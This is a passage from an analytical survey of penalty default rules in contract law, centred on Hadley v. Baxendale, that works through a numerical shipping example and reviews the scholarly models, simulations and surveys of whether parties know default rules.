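Johnston objected in *Strategic Bargaining and the Economic Theory of Contract Default Rules* (1990) that the standard model leaves out bargaining. A haggling buyer wants the seller to think he puts little value on the deal and can't pay much, but under the information-forcing theory the miller is supposed to announce that he values it highly. In the standard model he can do so safely, because identical competing carriers use this information only to decide how much care to take. A carrier with some power over its price will also use it to decide how much to charge.

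Suppose there is only one carrier, and a miller with 1,000 at stake could instead send the shaft with his own man at a total cost of 300. The carrier can't tell its customers apart and charges them all 40, because most of them won't pay more. If the miller keeps quiet, he pays 40 and bears an expected loss of 90, for a total of 130. If he explains that his mill is standing idle, the carrier can offer him full cover for 299 and refuse anything else. Keeping quiet leaves him 170 better off than sending his own man, but only because the carrier doesn't know his situation. Economists call this gain an informational rent, and he would give it up by speaking.

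A carrier does not need to be a monopolist to keep a high-loss shipper silent. In the competitive example, the shipper saves 30 by speaking. A carrier may compete hard for ordinary customers but expect a miller in a hurry not to shop around. The miller will then stay silent if he thinks the carrier would respond to his speaking by adding more than 30 to the price.

Johnston argued that this problem is worse under the Hadley rule than under full compensation. When carriers are liable for all losses, a carrier with market power charges a high price, and some low-loss shippers would rather not ship at all. Such a shipper can offer to ship for a lower price with less cover. The carrier gains a customer by agreeing, and it may be worth agreeing even if the carrier suspects a bluff. Under the Hadley rule, the high-loss shipper has to speak, and he is already a customer. Offering him fuller cover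 doesn't win the carrier his business, so its profit has to come from the higher price. In the simplest of Johnston's models, where the carrier's care is fixed, there may be no price for full cover that both sides would accept.

He then allowed the carrier to vary its care, which gives the miller something to gain by speaking, and supposed that the shipper doesn't know how often the carrier is late. The carrier wants to seem reliable to win the business, but a shipper who believes that only one delivery in fifty is late expects an uncovered loss of 18, not 90, and won't pay 50 more to insure against it. To sell him the fuller cover, the carrier would have to admit that one delivery in ten is late, and he might then take his shaft elsewhere.

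Competition doesn't necessarily lead carriers to speak. Suppose a careful carrier always spends the extra 10 and is late 5% of the time, while a cheap one is late 10% of the time. If liability is limited to 100, the careful carrier's expected costs are 15 and the cheap one's are 10. If they are fully liable for a loss of 1,000, the figures are 60 and 100. Limited liability therefore puts the careful carrier at a disadvantage, and its high price already marks it as careful. It has little reason to mention fuller cover, which sells best to people who fear delays. The cheap carrier could truthfully tell shippers that they need the cover, but the careful carrier can provide it for less.

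Johnston offered these as stylised stories, not a general theory, and several of his results hold only for some distributions of shippers' losses. One of his illustrations also weakens the argument. To show that parties can opt out with little drafting, he pointed to household movers and Federal Express, whose standard terms vary the price with the amount of liability the carrier accepts. A carrier that publishes such a scale in advance can't raise its price after learning what a particular customer stands to lose. It may still build a large profit into the scale, but as long as it adds less than 30 for the high-loss shipper, he will choose the fuller cover and reveal that his losses are high.

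Johnston also looked for evidence that parties speak up. In hundreds of decided cases on consequential damages, spanning about 120 years, he found almost nobody who claimed to have warned the other side of unusually large losses. Under the information-forcing theory, one would expect to see such warnings in the cases, since a party suing for a large loss would want to mention having given one. But a carrier that agreed to cover a large loss for a price has little to dispute afterwards, so the cases that reach court are a poor sample of what parties tell each other. Johnston himself called the survey informal and found no conclusive evidence either way.

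He thought the theory also fits badly with related parts of contract law. Courts are reluctant to enforce clauses that fix damages in advance, which are the simplest way for a miller to disclose his likely losses, as the theory requires. And economists read the American case of *Laidlaw v. Organ* (1817) as letting a party withhold some kinds of valuable information, which is hard to reconcile with a rule meant to make parties disclose it.

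### Uncertain losses

Adler objects that the standard model wrongly treats losses as certain, and this objection applies even if carriers compete perfectly. He points out that the miller might have had a mechanic working on the engine while the shaft was on the road, in which case the miller's loss would have depended on whether the mechanic succeeded. A high-loss shipper may therefore lose more from a delay than other shippers and also be more likely to lose anything at all.

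In Adler's illustration, a failed delivery gives a low-value shipper a 60% chance of losing $100 and a high-value shipper a 90% chance of losing $200. If recovery is limited to $100, a failed delivery costs the carrier an average of $60 for the low-value shipper and $90 for the high-value shipper. As long as the carrier can't tell which shipper is which, the others pay part of the high-value shipper's share. The carrier can't easily identify him after a loss either, because he claims $100 and doesn't document the rest. If he asks for fuller cover, he reveals that he is expensive to serve, and the carrier charges him the full cost of his ordinary losses as well as the unusual ones.

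The shipping example shows how this can keep the high-loss shipper quiet. Suppose that a delay costs a low-loss shipper 100 one time in ten, because he usually has a spare. A high-loss shipper always loses, but he loses 300 rather than 1,000, and disclosure costs 2. With liability limited to 100, the carrier expects to pay 1 to each low-loss customer and 10 to each high-loss customer, so it charges everyone the average of 2.80. The high-loss shipper expects to bear another 20 himself, so silence costs him 22.80. If he speaks, the carrier takes extra care and charges him 25, and disclosure brings his total to 27. He stays silent, and would do so even if disclosure were free, although the extra care would have cost 10 and saved 15 in expected losses.

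The high-loss shipper stays silent because speaking would lose him a subsidy of 7.20. His ordinary cover costs the carrier 10, but he pays only 2.80 for it while he is anonymous. If low-loss shippers had lost 100 from every delay, as in the original version, silence would have cost him 30 and he would have spoken.

But the subsidy can never exceed 10, because it applies only to the first 100 of the miller's loss, while the benefit of extra care grows with his whole loss. If his loss is again 1,000 and disclosure again costs 10, staying silent costs him 92.80 and speaking costs him 70. The millers with the most to lose therefore still disclose. Those who stay silent have moderately unusual losses, so extra care is worth less to them.

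Adler also worried about partial pools. As high-loss shippers leave the pool, the price for those who stay falls from 2.80 towards 1, so each departure makes silence more attractive to the rest. In some markets, a few may speak while others in the same position stay silent. A lawmaker would find it hard to predict how many would speak, and Adler thought it unclear whether the parties would settle into any stable pattern.

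He considered a different default that would remove the subsidy, under which the law awards every victim of a breach a flat sum equal to the low-loss shipper's average loss. In the example this is 10 for each late delivery. Everyone then pays 1. Silence costs the high-loss shipper 30, so he speaks. But nine in ten low-loss shippers whose goods arrive late will collect 10 for a delay that cost them nothing, so some people will welcome delays or invent them. The tenth loses 100 and gets the same 10, which matters if he is averse to risk.

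Adler extended the argument to parties who are likely to cause losses. His model starts from *Empire Volkswagen v. World Wide Volkswagen Corp.*, a dispute over exclusive sales rights in a franchise. Some firms know that they are unusually likely to break a contract and to be unable to pay for it. A lawmaker might choose a default that such firms especially dislike, hoping that they will reveal themselves by asking for a different one. But a firm may prefer to accept the harsh term, because asking to change it would reveal that the firm is a bad risk. Adler thought that the model was probably fanciful, and that its improbability illustrated how hard it is to generalise from *Hadley*.

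Ayres and Gertner replied to Adler in the same 1999 issue of the *Stanford Law Review*, as did Bebchuk and Shavell. By Adler's account in *Hadley Reprise*, both pairs accepted his central point that a pool can form on a penalty default even when the shipper has the bargaining power and need not fear exploitation by the carrier, but answered that such a pool is neither inevitable nor necessarily common. Adler agreed. He explained that an earlier draft had gone further and treated uncertainty about separation as a reason to prefer traditional defaults, but that he had removed the statement as "glib" because it did not specify the advantages of the traditional approach.

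Both sides can find support in the example, since the miller with 300 at stake stays silent and the miller with 1,000 at stake speaks. The two sides disagree about how many shippers are like each miller, which can't be determined from a model.

### Blanket opt-out

Either side of the contract can make a blanket opt-out. Shippers may do so by routinely declaring high losses. A firm that sends a thousand parcels a year may find it easier to stamp "delay will cause heavy loss" on all of them than to sort out the urgent ones. The stamp costs almost nothing, so if the carrier doesn't charge extra for stamped parcels, even a small chance of a large loss is reason enough to use it. The carrier can then no longer claim that it had no reason to foresee an unusual loss. It is effectively back under full compensation, taking extra care with every parcel and charging 24.

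Separation therefore requires that speaking be worthwhile only for high-loss shippers. The carrier can achieve this through its prices. If it charges 60 for any parcel with the stamp, low-loss shippers will leave the stamp off because they already have full cover for 10.

Whether the carrier gets the chance to charge for cover depends partly on the law. Johnston describes the modern American rule as requiring only that the party in breach had reason to foresee the loss when it made the contract. Justice Oliver Wendell Holmes had read the Hadley rule more strictly, making a party liable only to the extent it would presumably have agreed to if asked. On Holmes's reading, a stamp alone protects the shipper much less. A shipper who wants cover has to get the carrier's agreement, and the carrier can then name a price.

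Carriers can opt out by printing a limit of 100 on every consignment note. If courts award full compensation, such a clause mostly restores the terms of the Hadley rule, which suits the low-loss shippers. The clause is more harmful if the limit applies whatever the shipper has told the carrier, because the miller's explanation then gets him neither compensation above the limit nor extra care. He bears his 90, the average cost per shipper is 28, and the carrier does not know which of its customers has an idle mill.

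But some standard forms, such as the movers' and couriers' terms that Johnston mentions, offer the customer a choice of cover at different prices, and his choice reveals information. Competition should lead carriers to offer that choice, since it is worth 30 to each high-loss shipper in the example. A carrier will keep a blanket limit if a separate service would add more than 30 to each such shipper's price, which is likely where high-loss shippers are rare and so few customers share the fixed costs.

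Lawmakers can influence this by deciding what counts as opting out. In *Regulating Opt-Out*, Ayres called the rules that determine this "altering rules" and argued that they should take account of the harm from various kinds of error as well as the burden of altering the default. Opting out should therefore not always be as easy as possible. A court might, for instance, ignore any declaration that did not state a figure for the particular shipment. The miller would need a minute to comply, while the firm with the rubber stamp would need a minute for each of a thousand parcels.

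Such a requirement also deters some honest shippers from declaring their losses. In the example, if it raises the cost of disclosure from 10 to 15, the smallest loss worth declaring rises from 400 to 500.

### A discount for speaking

In the 2006 Florida State University Law Review symposium, Maskin questioned whether a penalty is necessary. He argued that carriers could promise everyone full compensation and give a small discount to buyers who state their valuation.

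In the shipping example, a carrier that can't tell its customers apart takes extra care with all of them, at an average cost of 24. If it could tell them apart, it would take extra care only with the high-loss shippers, and its average cost would be 20. The information is therefore worth 4 per customer. The carrier can charge 24 to anyone who says nothing and 22 to anyone who states what a delay would cost him, whatever figure he gives. A high-loss shipper recovers his full loss either way, so he saves 2 by disclosing it. Competition among carriers would increase the discount until they were only covering their costs.

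This removes the obstacles that Johnston and Adler found. In the disclosure condition, the miller gets a price cut instead of a price increase. He keeps any subsidy he was getting from the low-loss shippers. If the carrier commits to the discount before it hears his figure, it can't use the figure against him.

However, the scheme works only if disclosure is very cheap. The discount can't exceed the value of the information, which is 4 per customer here, so if disclosure costs 10, no customer will disclose. The scheme might work if a shipper only had to fill in a box on a form. Even then, every customer would have to fill it in, whereas under the Hadley rule only the high-loss shippers have to speak. If disclosure costs 1, the average cost is 21 under Maskin's scheme and 20.20 under the Hadley rule.

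Competition is another difficulty, because under the scheme a low-loss shipper pays at least 20 for a service that costs the carrier 10. If switching is easy, a rival that offers compensation limited to 100 for a price of 11 will attract him. As low-loss shippers leave, the price of full compensation rises towards 60. The carriers do learn which shippers are which, but only because the low-loss shippers have opted out, and the high-loss shipper loses his subsidy.

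It is also doubtful that the figures would be true. A shipper gains nothing by overstating his loss only if he would be fully compensated for a delay. In practice he usually has to argue about his claim, and perhaps pay a lawyer, so he would rather have his goods on time. If a high figure gets his parcel better care and the same discount, a low-loss shipper may as well write 1,000. When all low-loss shippers do so, the carrier has given the discount without learning whose losses are high.

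Johnston had considered a similar scheme in 1990, in two footnotes. He noted that a carrier could afford to pay high-loss shippers to identify themselves, because it could then take suitable care, but low-loss shippers would claim to be high-loss ones to collect the payment. He proposed checking the stated loss afterwards. He suggested that this need for checking might explain why courts examine clauses that fix damages in advance, since their scrutiny gives the parties some assurance that the stated sum is genuine.

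The example gives some support to Ayres, who defended penalty defaults against Maskin in the same issue. Maskin's scheme shows that a carrier can sometimes get the information without a penalty, but not that the penalty is inefficient, and the Hadley rule costs less when high-loss shippers are few and willing to speak. When they would rather stay pooled with other shippers, as in the version with uncertain losses, the discount could draw out the information when the Hadley rule doesn't, although the information in that version is worth only 1 per customer. A discount for stating one's losses also doesn't help a customer who is mistaken about what he can recover, which is the kind of case Ayres preferred.

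All these models, including Maskin's, describe a single market with figures that the carriers know. In the example, the limit of 100 works because it matches what an ordinary shipper loses in that market. Suppose a court takes its idea of an ordinary loss from another trade and sets the limit at 500. The carrier then charges 18 and takes no extra care. Silence costs the high-loss shipper 68, slightly less than the 70 he would pay if he spoke, so he stays silent. The low-loss shippers pay 8 more than before, and the average cost is 28, as high as in any row of the table. This sensitivity to the limit gives some support to Schwartz and Scott's doubts about defaults that have to serve many different trades.

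## Estimates of what a rule-maker would have to know

Legal scholars have proposed many penalty defaults, but Schwartz and Scott argue that the efficient ones that drafters of contract law can create are "a null set" and will remain so. The drafters they mean are the professors and lawyers who work for two private American bodies, the American Law Institute and the National Conference of Commissioners on Uniform State Laws, which produce the Uniform Commercial Code and the Restatements. The Restatements set out judge-made law in the form of a code. The claim does not extend to courts, and it covers only contracts between businesses.

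To write a good penalty default for shipping, on their account, drafters would have to know:

- which terms might suit the parties, such as a limit of 100 or full compensation
- which side has the private information, and what the other side needs to learn
- how the informed side would respond to each possible rule, since different rules draw out different information
- how many customers there are of each type
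- what it costs each type to opt out

Drafters would need all this information again for railways, trucking firms and airlines, and for the many kinds of customer each serves. But they have no fact-finding staff, can't hold hearings or call expert witnesses, and can't afford to commission studies. Schwartz and Scott raise the issue because academics like penalty defaults and are often the drafters, so the idea could end up in a third Restatement of contracts or a revised Code.

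### When a rule works but is the wrong one

The shipping example shows how much can depend on one item in this list, the cost of disclosure. The table changes only that cost, which was 10 before. Four shippers in five still lose 100 from a delay, and the fifth loses 1,000. The Hadley rule still limits a silent shipper's recovery to 100.

| Cost of disclosure | Do high-loss shippers speak under the Hadley rule? | Average cost, Hadley rule | Average cost, full compensation |
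|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | Yes | 21 | 24 |
| 10 | Yes | 22 | 28 |
| 15 | Yes | 23 | 24 |
| 20 | Yes | 24 | 24 |
| 30 | Yes | 26 | 24 |
| 50 | No | 28 | 24 |

The Hadley rule has the lower average cost only when disclosure costs less than 20. Under full compensation, with everyone silent, the carrier spends 10 on extra care for each low-loss shipper and prevents only 5 of expected loss. The Hadley rule avoids that waste, and there are four low-loss shippers to every high-loss one, so each disclosure saves 20. (Below 14, as before, the low-loss shippers opt out of full compensation, which accounts for the 28.)

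The high-loss shipper doesn't consider the overall saving of 20. Disclosing lowers his bill from 100 to 60, before the cost of disclosure, so he discloses whenever that cost is less than 40. When disclosure costs between 20 and 40, the rule draws out the information but costs more than it saves. When it costs more than 40, no shipper discloses, and the carrier takes no extra care with anyone's goods.

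Suppose disclosure costs 30 and a drafter checks how the rule is working. Every high-loss shipper discloses, and carriers take extra care with only the parcels that warrant it. The rule even meets the requirement Schwartz and Scott put to Ayres, that disclosure should count only if it leads to more efficient performance. Yet the drafter cannot tell from watching the market that full compensation would have been cheaper.

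The proportion of high-loss shippers matters as much. If disclosure still costs 30 but only one shipper in ten is high-loss, extra care under full compensation would save the carrier 9.50 per parcel and cost it 10. The carrier therefore doesn't take extra care, and the average cost is 19, compared with 18 under the Hadley rule. High-loss shippers behave as they did when they were one in five, but the Hadley rule is now the better choice.

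### Pens, Coca-Cola and cake

Posner had made a related complaint in 2003 about economic models of contract law in general. He thought nobody could measure their key variables, such as how much different buyers value performance, and that nobody could add up the effects even with those measurements. *Empirically Assessing Hadley v. Baxendale* (Geis 2005) tried to do both.

He took his data from marketing, where researchers routinely estimate what people will pay. Klaus Wertenbroch and Bernd Skiera had sold people cans of Coca-Cola, slices of pound cake and ergonomic pens. Each person named the most they would pay, and the researchers then drew a price at random. If the price was no higher than the offer, the person had to buy at that price; otherwise they could not buy. People who name too low a figure may miss a bargain, and those who name too high a figure may have to overpay, so the best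 course is to tell the truth. The pen study used a convenience sample of 165 university students, and the Coca-Cola and cake studies had 100 participants each. Most offers for the pen were low (the average was $1.38), but one person offered $16.

Geis fitted a curve to each set of offers and had a computer draw 100 imaginary buyers from it. He counted the first 20 cents of a buyer's valuation as ordinary loss and the rest as the unusual loss that the Hadley rule concerns. Sellers could spend 20 cents on care for a 50% chance of performing the contract, 40 cents for 70%, or 75 cents for 90%. Opting out cost any buyer 5 cents. Once a fifth of the buyers had identified themselves, sellers drew conclusions about the silent ones and adjusted their care. The program calculated what everyone would do under the Hadley rule and under full compensation, then compared the total benefits. It ran 10,000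 rounds for each product, with 100 new buyers in each round.

The Hadley rule came out ahead in almost 90% of the trials for pens, 89% for Coca-Cola and 83% for cake. In the pen market its average advantage was about 5 cents per buyer.

Only the pen result fits the theory of penalty defaults. A few buyers valued the pen highly, and under the Hadley rule they asked for the best care and got it. Too few buyers valued Coca-Cola or cake highly for sellers to learn much from them, so almost everyone stayed pooled. The Hadley rule usually did better in those two markets, mainly because full compensation led more buyers to speak. Enough low-value buyers asked for less care that sellers took the silent ones to be high-value buyers. Many of the silent buyers were low-value buyers who hadn't thought it worth 5 cents to speak, and sellers spent too much on their care.

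Geis measured only the spread of valuations and assumed all the other figures. When he varied those assumptions, the results changed a great deal. The table gives some of his reruns for the pen market, each with 500 trials.

| Change to the assumptions | Trials in which the Hadley rule does better |
|---|---|
| None | About 90% |
| Chance of an unusual loss varies widely and is higher for high-value buyers | 14% |
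| Opting out costs low-value buyers 1 cent instead of 5 | 12% |
| Opting out costs high-value buyers $5 instead of 5 cents | 7% |
| The lowest level of care costs 5 cents and succeeds 35% of the time | 29% |
| The same, and the highest level costs 60 cents and succeeds 80% of the time | 3% |

The second row models Adler's objection about uncertain losses. Geis found that the objection reversed the result only when the chance of loss both varied widely and was related to how much buyers valued the pen. When the chance varied widely but was unrelated to that value, the Hadley rule still won 59% of the time. The second row's result also depends on how sellers interpret silence. When Geis had sellers wait until 40% of buyers, rather than 20%, had identified themselves as low-value, the Hadley rule was ahead again.

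Geis answered part of Posner's complaint by showing that researchers can measure valuations, at least for things people buy at a counter, and that a simulation can add up many effects at once. But a 4-cent difference in the cost of opting out was enough to change which rule was better, and nobody had measured that cost. The simulation also assumes that sellers compete perfectly, so it doesn't address Johnston's objection. And the losses it models are very different from those of an idle mill. A student who would pay $2 for a pen counts as standing to suffer an unusual loss of $1.80 if he doesn't get it. Geis acknowledged that researchers still had to try the method on more complicated markets.

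### One rule or many

Drafters would need less information if one rule could serve many trades. Geis (2006), in *An Experiment in the Optimal Precision of Contract Default Rules*, again used the Hadley rule and marketing data, this time to compare a single default for everyone with defaults customised for each market or even each party. He concluded that simple defaults often seem better, and that the law should usually leave finer adjustments to the parties. He limited his conclusions to this because he had again assumed the values of some variables.

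If the result holds more widely, it weakens Schwartz and Scott's demand for separate rules for railways, truckers and airlines. It may not hold more widely, because the few consumer goods Geis studied are probably more alike than flour milling and air freight. The result also doesn't show that the single rule should be a penalty default, since the best single rule for several markets still depends on the figures for those markets.

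### Where to put the limit

Most models of the Hadley rule address whether the law should cap damages. In *Quantifying Foreseeability*, Bar-Gill (2006) asked how high the cap should be. In his model, buyers' valuations run from 0 to 1, evenly spread in the basic version. A seller can spend money to make performance more likely, with diminishing returns. A buyer recovers her loss up to the cap unless she pays a communication cost to state her valuation, in which case she gets a price and level of care to match. Bar-Gill could not solve the model with algebra, so he used a computer to search for the cap that produced the most total benefit.

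Buyers in the model usually divide into four groups by valuation. The lowest group doesn't buy, the next speaks up to get a lower price, the third stays silent and pays the common price, and the highest speaks up to get full cover. A cap therefore does more than separate two types of buyer. Raising it, for example, raises the common price, which leads some silent buyers to pay the cost of speaking up.

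When communication cost 0.2% of the average valuation, the best cap was at about the 90th percentile, so the default fully covered nine buyers in ten. The best cap was lower when communication cost more or when sellers could prevent breaches more cheaply, but it always stayed well above the average loss. Bar-Gill took this as support for courts' modern tendency to apply the Hadley limit narrowly. A cap this high penalises only a few buyers, and it is more like full compensation than a rule meant to make buyers disclose information.

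Bar-Gill also estimated the loss from setting the cap 50% too high or 50% too low, taking the worse of the two results. When communication cost 2% of the average valuation, the mistake lost almost 1% of the total benefit available. When it cost around 10%, the mistake lost almost 10%. On these figures, drafters need precise information only where communication is expensive. But this holds only under Bar-Gill's assumptions that sellers compete perfectly and that buyers and sellers know which rule the court will apply, even if that rule is mistaken.

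The caps near the 90th percentile were the best only because Bar-Gill had ruled out caps close to zero. He thought courts would resist a default under which a party who breaks a contract owes nothing. When he considered such a default, it often did better where communication costs were low, and excluding it lost up to 10% of the available benefit for some values of the parameters. Under his equations, a seller who owes nothing spends nothing on care and therefore never performs. A silent buyer gets nothing, so every buyer worth serving has a reason to state her valuation.

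A limit of zero is the harshest possible penalty default, and it also solves one of the problems in the shipping example. In the version with uncertain losses, a high-loss shipper with 300 at stake stayed silent so that the others would keep subsidising his ordinary cover. A zero limit removes that cover and so the subsidy. Silence then costs him 30 instead of 22.80, while speaking still costs him 27, so he speaks. The rule-maker also doesn't have to know what an ordinary loss is in that trade. The example is favourable to the rule, however, because it assumes that ordinary care costs the carrier nothing. A real carrier that owed nothing might be careless with every parcel, so that every shipper would have to ask for cover. Bar-Gill suggested zero defaults only for particular kinds of loss, such as lost retail profits, for which Ayres had already proposed one.

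Bar-Gill accepted that the figures his model needs are hard to find, but he thought rough estimates would still improve the law. He considered the cost of communication the most important figure. Its effect on behaviour may depend on the rule the law adopts. The laboratory study *Testing the Endowment Effect for Default Rules* (2017) modelled the Hadley clause as a right to swap a lottery for a safe payment. People wanted substantially more to give up this right than they would pay to get it. A rule-maker who measures how readily shippers ask for cover under one default may therefore misjudge how they would behave under the other.

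### Whether other defaults need less

One reply to Schwartz and Scott is that majoritarian defaults also require information. They agree, and they make much the same case against majoritarian defaults, but they add that penalty defaults require at least as much information. To identify the term most parties would prefer, drafters have to know how many would prefer each term. To identify the best term, they also have to know how much each group gains or loses under it and what opting out would cost.

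Schwartz and Scott illustrate this with a termination clause for contracts between electronics makers and retailers. In one version, two-thirds of the pairs prefer the first of two rules, gaining 100 each from it and nothing from the second. The other third gain 175 each from the second rule and lose 50 each under the first. For every three pairs, the first rule produces a total gain of 200 − 50 = 150 and the second produces 175, so the second is better even though most pairs prefer the first.

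They then suppose that the minority pair can write its own term for 30, and still recommend the second rule. This is a mistake, because they add the 30 to the 175 that the minority pair would lose, but a pair that opts out keeps the 175 and loses only the 30. The first rule then produces 200 + 175 − 30, or 345. The second produces at most 315, when both majority pairs opt out for 30 each. The majority's rule is better, and choosing the wrong one costs only 30 for every three pairs. If opting out is cheap and both parties want to do it, drafters only need to know which rule most pairs prefer.

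That argument is weaker for a penalty default. The informed party may stay silent to avoid a higher price or keep a subsidy, even when speaking is nearly free, so the loss from a wrong penalty default can be much larger than the cost of opting out. Schwartz and Scott note that the same can happen with an ordinary default, since a buyer who asks for a long warranty may lead the seller to suspect that the buyer is careless. But only a penalty default depends on the informed party being willing to reveal what it knows.

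The reply therefore shows that a lack of information is no reason to prefer majoritarian defaults in general, but not that drafters could find the right penalty default for each trade.

A rule-maker may not always need these estimates. Schwartz and Scott would keep the information-forcing rule against indefinite agreements, which applies the same way in every trade, so nobody has to know how many bakeries or mills there are of each type. The Hadley rule doesn't state a figure. A court decides afterwards what loss the carrier could have foreseen in the particular trade, so the drafter doesn't need an estimate, but carriers and shippers have to guess what the court will decide.

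## Surveys of whether people know the default rules

The economic models of the Hadley rule assume that shippers know it. A shipper who has never heard of the rule still loses money under it when his goods arrive late, but it gives him no reason to tell the carrier beforehand what a delay would cost him. A penalty default can motivate only parties who expect the penalty when they make the contract.

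### Why a party may not expect the penalty

A penalised party weighs the cost of speaking against the loss he expects from staying silent. That expected loss is p × L, where p is the chance of a breach and L is the part of his loss he won't be able to recover, both as he sees them. In the basic shipping example, a high-loss shipper who knows the figures puts p at 10% and L at 900. He expects to lose 90 by staying silent, and speaking costs him 60, so he speaks.

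He may stay silent because he doesn't know the rule. If he thinks a court would award him his whole loss, L is zero, and he has no reason to speak no matter how likely he thinks a delay is.

He may know the rule but never think about delay, so p is effectively zero. Lawyers would say he has not foreseen the contingency.

Or he may know the rule and have thought about delay, but consider it too unlikely to matter. When L is 900, he speaks only if he thinks the chance of a delay is above one in fifteen. If he thinks one delivery in twenty is late, he expects to lose 45 and says nothing.

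Publicising the rule would help only the shipper who doesn't know it. A shipper who hasn't thought about delay needs a reminder when he hands over the goods. Neither publicity nor a reminder would change the mind of a shipper who thinks delays are rare, and if he is right, he saves money by keeping quiet.

A shipper also has to know that he can escape the rule in Hadley by telling the carrier about his unusual loss. Some people do this without knowing any law, and their disclosure is useful, but the rule didn't cause it. In the printed report, for example, the Hadleys' servant tells the carriers' clerk that the mill is stopped, probably only because he wanted them to hurry.

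### What workers believe about dismissal

The fullest evidence on whether people know default rules comes from American employment law. The default in nearly every state is employment at will, so an employer may dismiss a worker for any reason or none, with exceptions such as racial discrimination. The legal scholar Richard Epstein, who defended the rule in 1984, thought workers understood it. He pointed out that the phrase "at will" is two words long and means what it says.

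Kim (1997), in *Bargaining with Imperfect Information*, tested this with a written survey in the autumn of 1996. She approached 398 people waiting to file unemployment claims at the six state offices in St. Louis and the surrounding county, and 337 took part. She chose claimants because they had recently held jobs and had to look for new ones, so they would soon be deciding whether to accept an employer's terms.

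Respondents read descriptions of eight dismissals and marked each one lawful or unlawful. They were asked to assume that there was no union, no discrimination and no agreement about the terms of the job, and to answer as they thought a court would, not as they would like.

| Reason for dismissal | Lawful in Missouri? | Respondents who called it unlawful |
|---|---|---|
| Company wants to hire someone cheaper | Yes | 82% |
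| Employee's work is unsatisfactory | Yes | 8% |
| Employee told a supervisor that a colleague was stealing | Yes | 79% |
| Company wrongly believes the employee stole money | Yes | 87% |
| Employee reported fire-code violations to the government | No | 89% |
| There is not enough work | Yes | 19% |
| Supervisor dislikes the employee | Yes | 89% |
| Employee refused to take part in illegal billing | No | 87% |

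Most respondents were right about the two unlawful dismissals, but probably not because they knew the exceptions to the at-will rule. Large majorities called each unfair dismissal unlawful, as if employers always needed a good reason. Kim set aside the two questions about dismissals for poor work and lack of work, because those are lawful whether or not employers need a good reason. On the other six, 63% of respondents got exactly two right, and fewer than 10% got more than half right. Respondents who had done some graduate study averaged 50%, and those without a high-school diploma averaged 35%, though each group had no more than 20 people.

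Kim also asked whether various statements by an employer would replace the at-will rule. Of the 60 respondents who had correctly answered that a company may dismiss a worker to hire someone cheaper, 58% thought it could not do so if its personnel manual promised dismissal only for "just and sufficient cause". Missouri courts did not treat such a promise in a manual as binding. The respondents who made this mistake knew the default but not how to contract around it, and might have thought they had already done so.

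In contrast, an earlier study by Deborah Schmedemann and Judi McLean Parks found public beliefs about some dismissal rights "fundamentally accurate". But Kim points out that the respondents were 220 business students and 46 practising lawyers, who filled in the survey as part of coursework on related topics. The questions covered only the procedures an employer must follow when dismissing someone for poor performance.

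Kim's sample may be unrepresentative because most of the claimants had just lost a job. They could have been better informed than other workers, if losing a job teaches people the law, or worse informed, if people who know the law choose safer jobs. She later repeated the survey in New York and California. In Kim (1999), *Norms, Learning, and Law*, she reports that answers followed very similar patterns in all three states, although Californian courts enforce employers' informal promises of job security much more readily than Missouri courts do. Most differences in respondents' background and experience mattered less than a widespread norm that dismissing someone without cause is unfair. Kim concluded that workers do not readily distinguish what the law is from what they think it should be. If so, being dismissed corrects their mistake less than one might hope.

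### Clauses that courts won't enforce

Workers sometimes underestimate their rights. Non-compete clauses forbid employees to work for a competitor after leaving. In *Subjective Beliefs about Contract Enforceability*, Prescott and Starr (2024) found that employees tend to believe these clauses are enforceable even when they clearly are not, and that this belief probably leads some of them to pass up better jobs.

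Kim's workers believed they had a protection they lacked, while Prescott and Starr's employees thought a restriction bound them when it didn't. Both groups may have mistaken a plausible-sounding norm (that dismissals need a reason, or that people should keep to what they sign) for the law. If so, we can't assume that people who don't know a default think it more favorable to them than it is. A shipper who wrongly thinks a carrier never owes anything for delay has a strong reason to ask for cover.

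None of these surveys asked about a rule that anyone claims is a penalty default. The at-will rule favours employers, who probably know the law better than workers do, so it gives them no reason to explain it. The non-compete studies concern a clause that employers add to the contract, and in a state such as California the rule against enforcing it is mandatory. There seems to be no survey of whether shippers know the Hadley rule, or whether small firms know that a court won't enforce most sales of goods without a written quantity. Shippers and merchants make contracts as part of their work, so they may know more than Kim's respondents did. The surveys of workers show only that widespread ignorance of an important default is possible.

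### What congressional drafters know

The closest evidence on a rule meant to draw out information comes from legislation. When a statute is ambiguous, American judges apply default presumptions about its meaning, known as canons. Judges and scholars sometimes defend a canon as a way of getting Congress to write more precisely, which works only if the people who draft statutes know the canon.

Gluck and Bressman (2013), in *Statutory Interpretation from the Inside*, interviewed 137 congressional counsels in 2011 and 2012. They chose counsels because members of Congress do not draft statutes themselves. The sample was split about evenly between the parties and between the House and the Senate, and covered twenty-six committees and the professional drafting offices. Each counsel answered the same 171 questions.

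Their knowledge varied from canon to canon. Most knew the presumption against preemption, under which courts assume that a federal statute does not override state law, and said it affected their drafting. Most also knew the *Chevron* doctrine, under which courts deferred to a government agency's reasonable reading of an ambiguous statute (the Supreme Court abandoned it in 2024). But the counsels were mostly unaware of clear statement rules, under which courts will not read a statute as having certain drastic effects, such as exposing states to lawsuits, unless the text plainly says so. These rules closely resemble penalty defaults, because Congress may get a result it does not want unless its drafters are explicit.

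The counsels also ignored some canons they knew. Courts presume, for instance, that no word in a statute is redundant, but drafters repeat themselves on purpose to satisfy political interests. In the second part of *Statutory Interpretation from the Inside*, Bressman and Gluck report that counsels repeatedly said that personnel and the structure and procedures of Congress shape the details of drafting. A drafter who knows a presumption may therefore have better reason to disregard it than to follow it, much like a miller who knows the Hadley rule but keeps quiet to avoid a higher price.

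The comparison with contracts is imperfect. Unlike a miller who forgets to mention his idle mill, a counsel who forgets a clear statement loses no money. But most of the counsels were lawyers who wrote statutes for a living, so they had much more opportunity to learn the presumptions than most parties to a contract have to learn a default.

### Setting the rule against the party who knows it

To deal with ignorance of default rules, Ayres and Gertner propose setting the default against the side that knows the law, usually a repeat player. Only that side has to know the default, because it must inform the other side to get a different term. Kim notes that they considered the case for a penalty particularly strong when the other side doesn't know the default.

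Kim applied this to her results. If employers needed just cause to dismiss a worker unless the parties agreed otherwise, an employer that wanted to dismiss workers without just cause would have to ask them to agree to it. The legal scholar Samuel Issacharoff had already suggested penalty defaults against employers because they know more than applicants about a worker's prospects in the firm. Kim added that employers also know more about the law.

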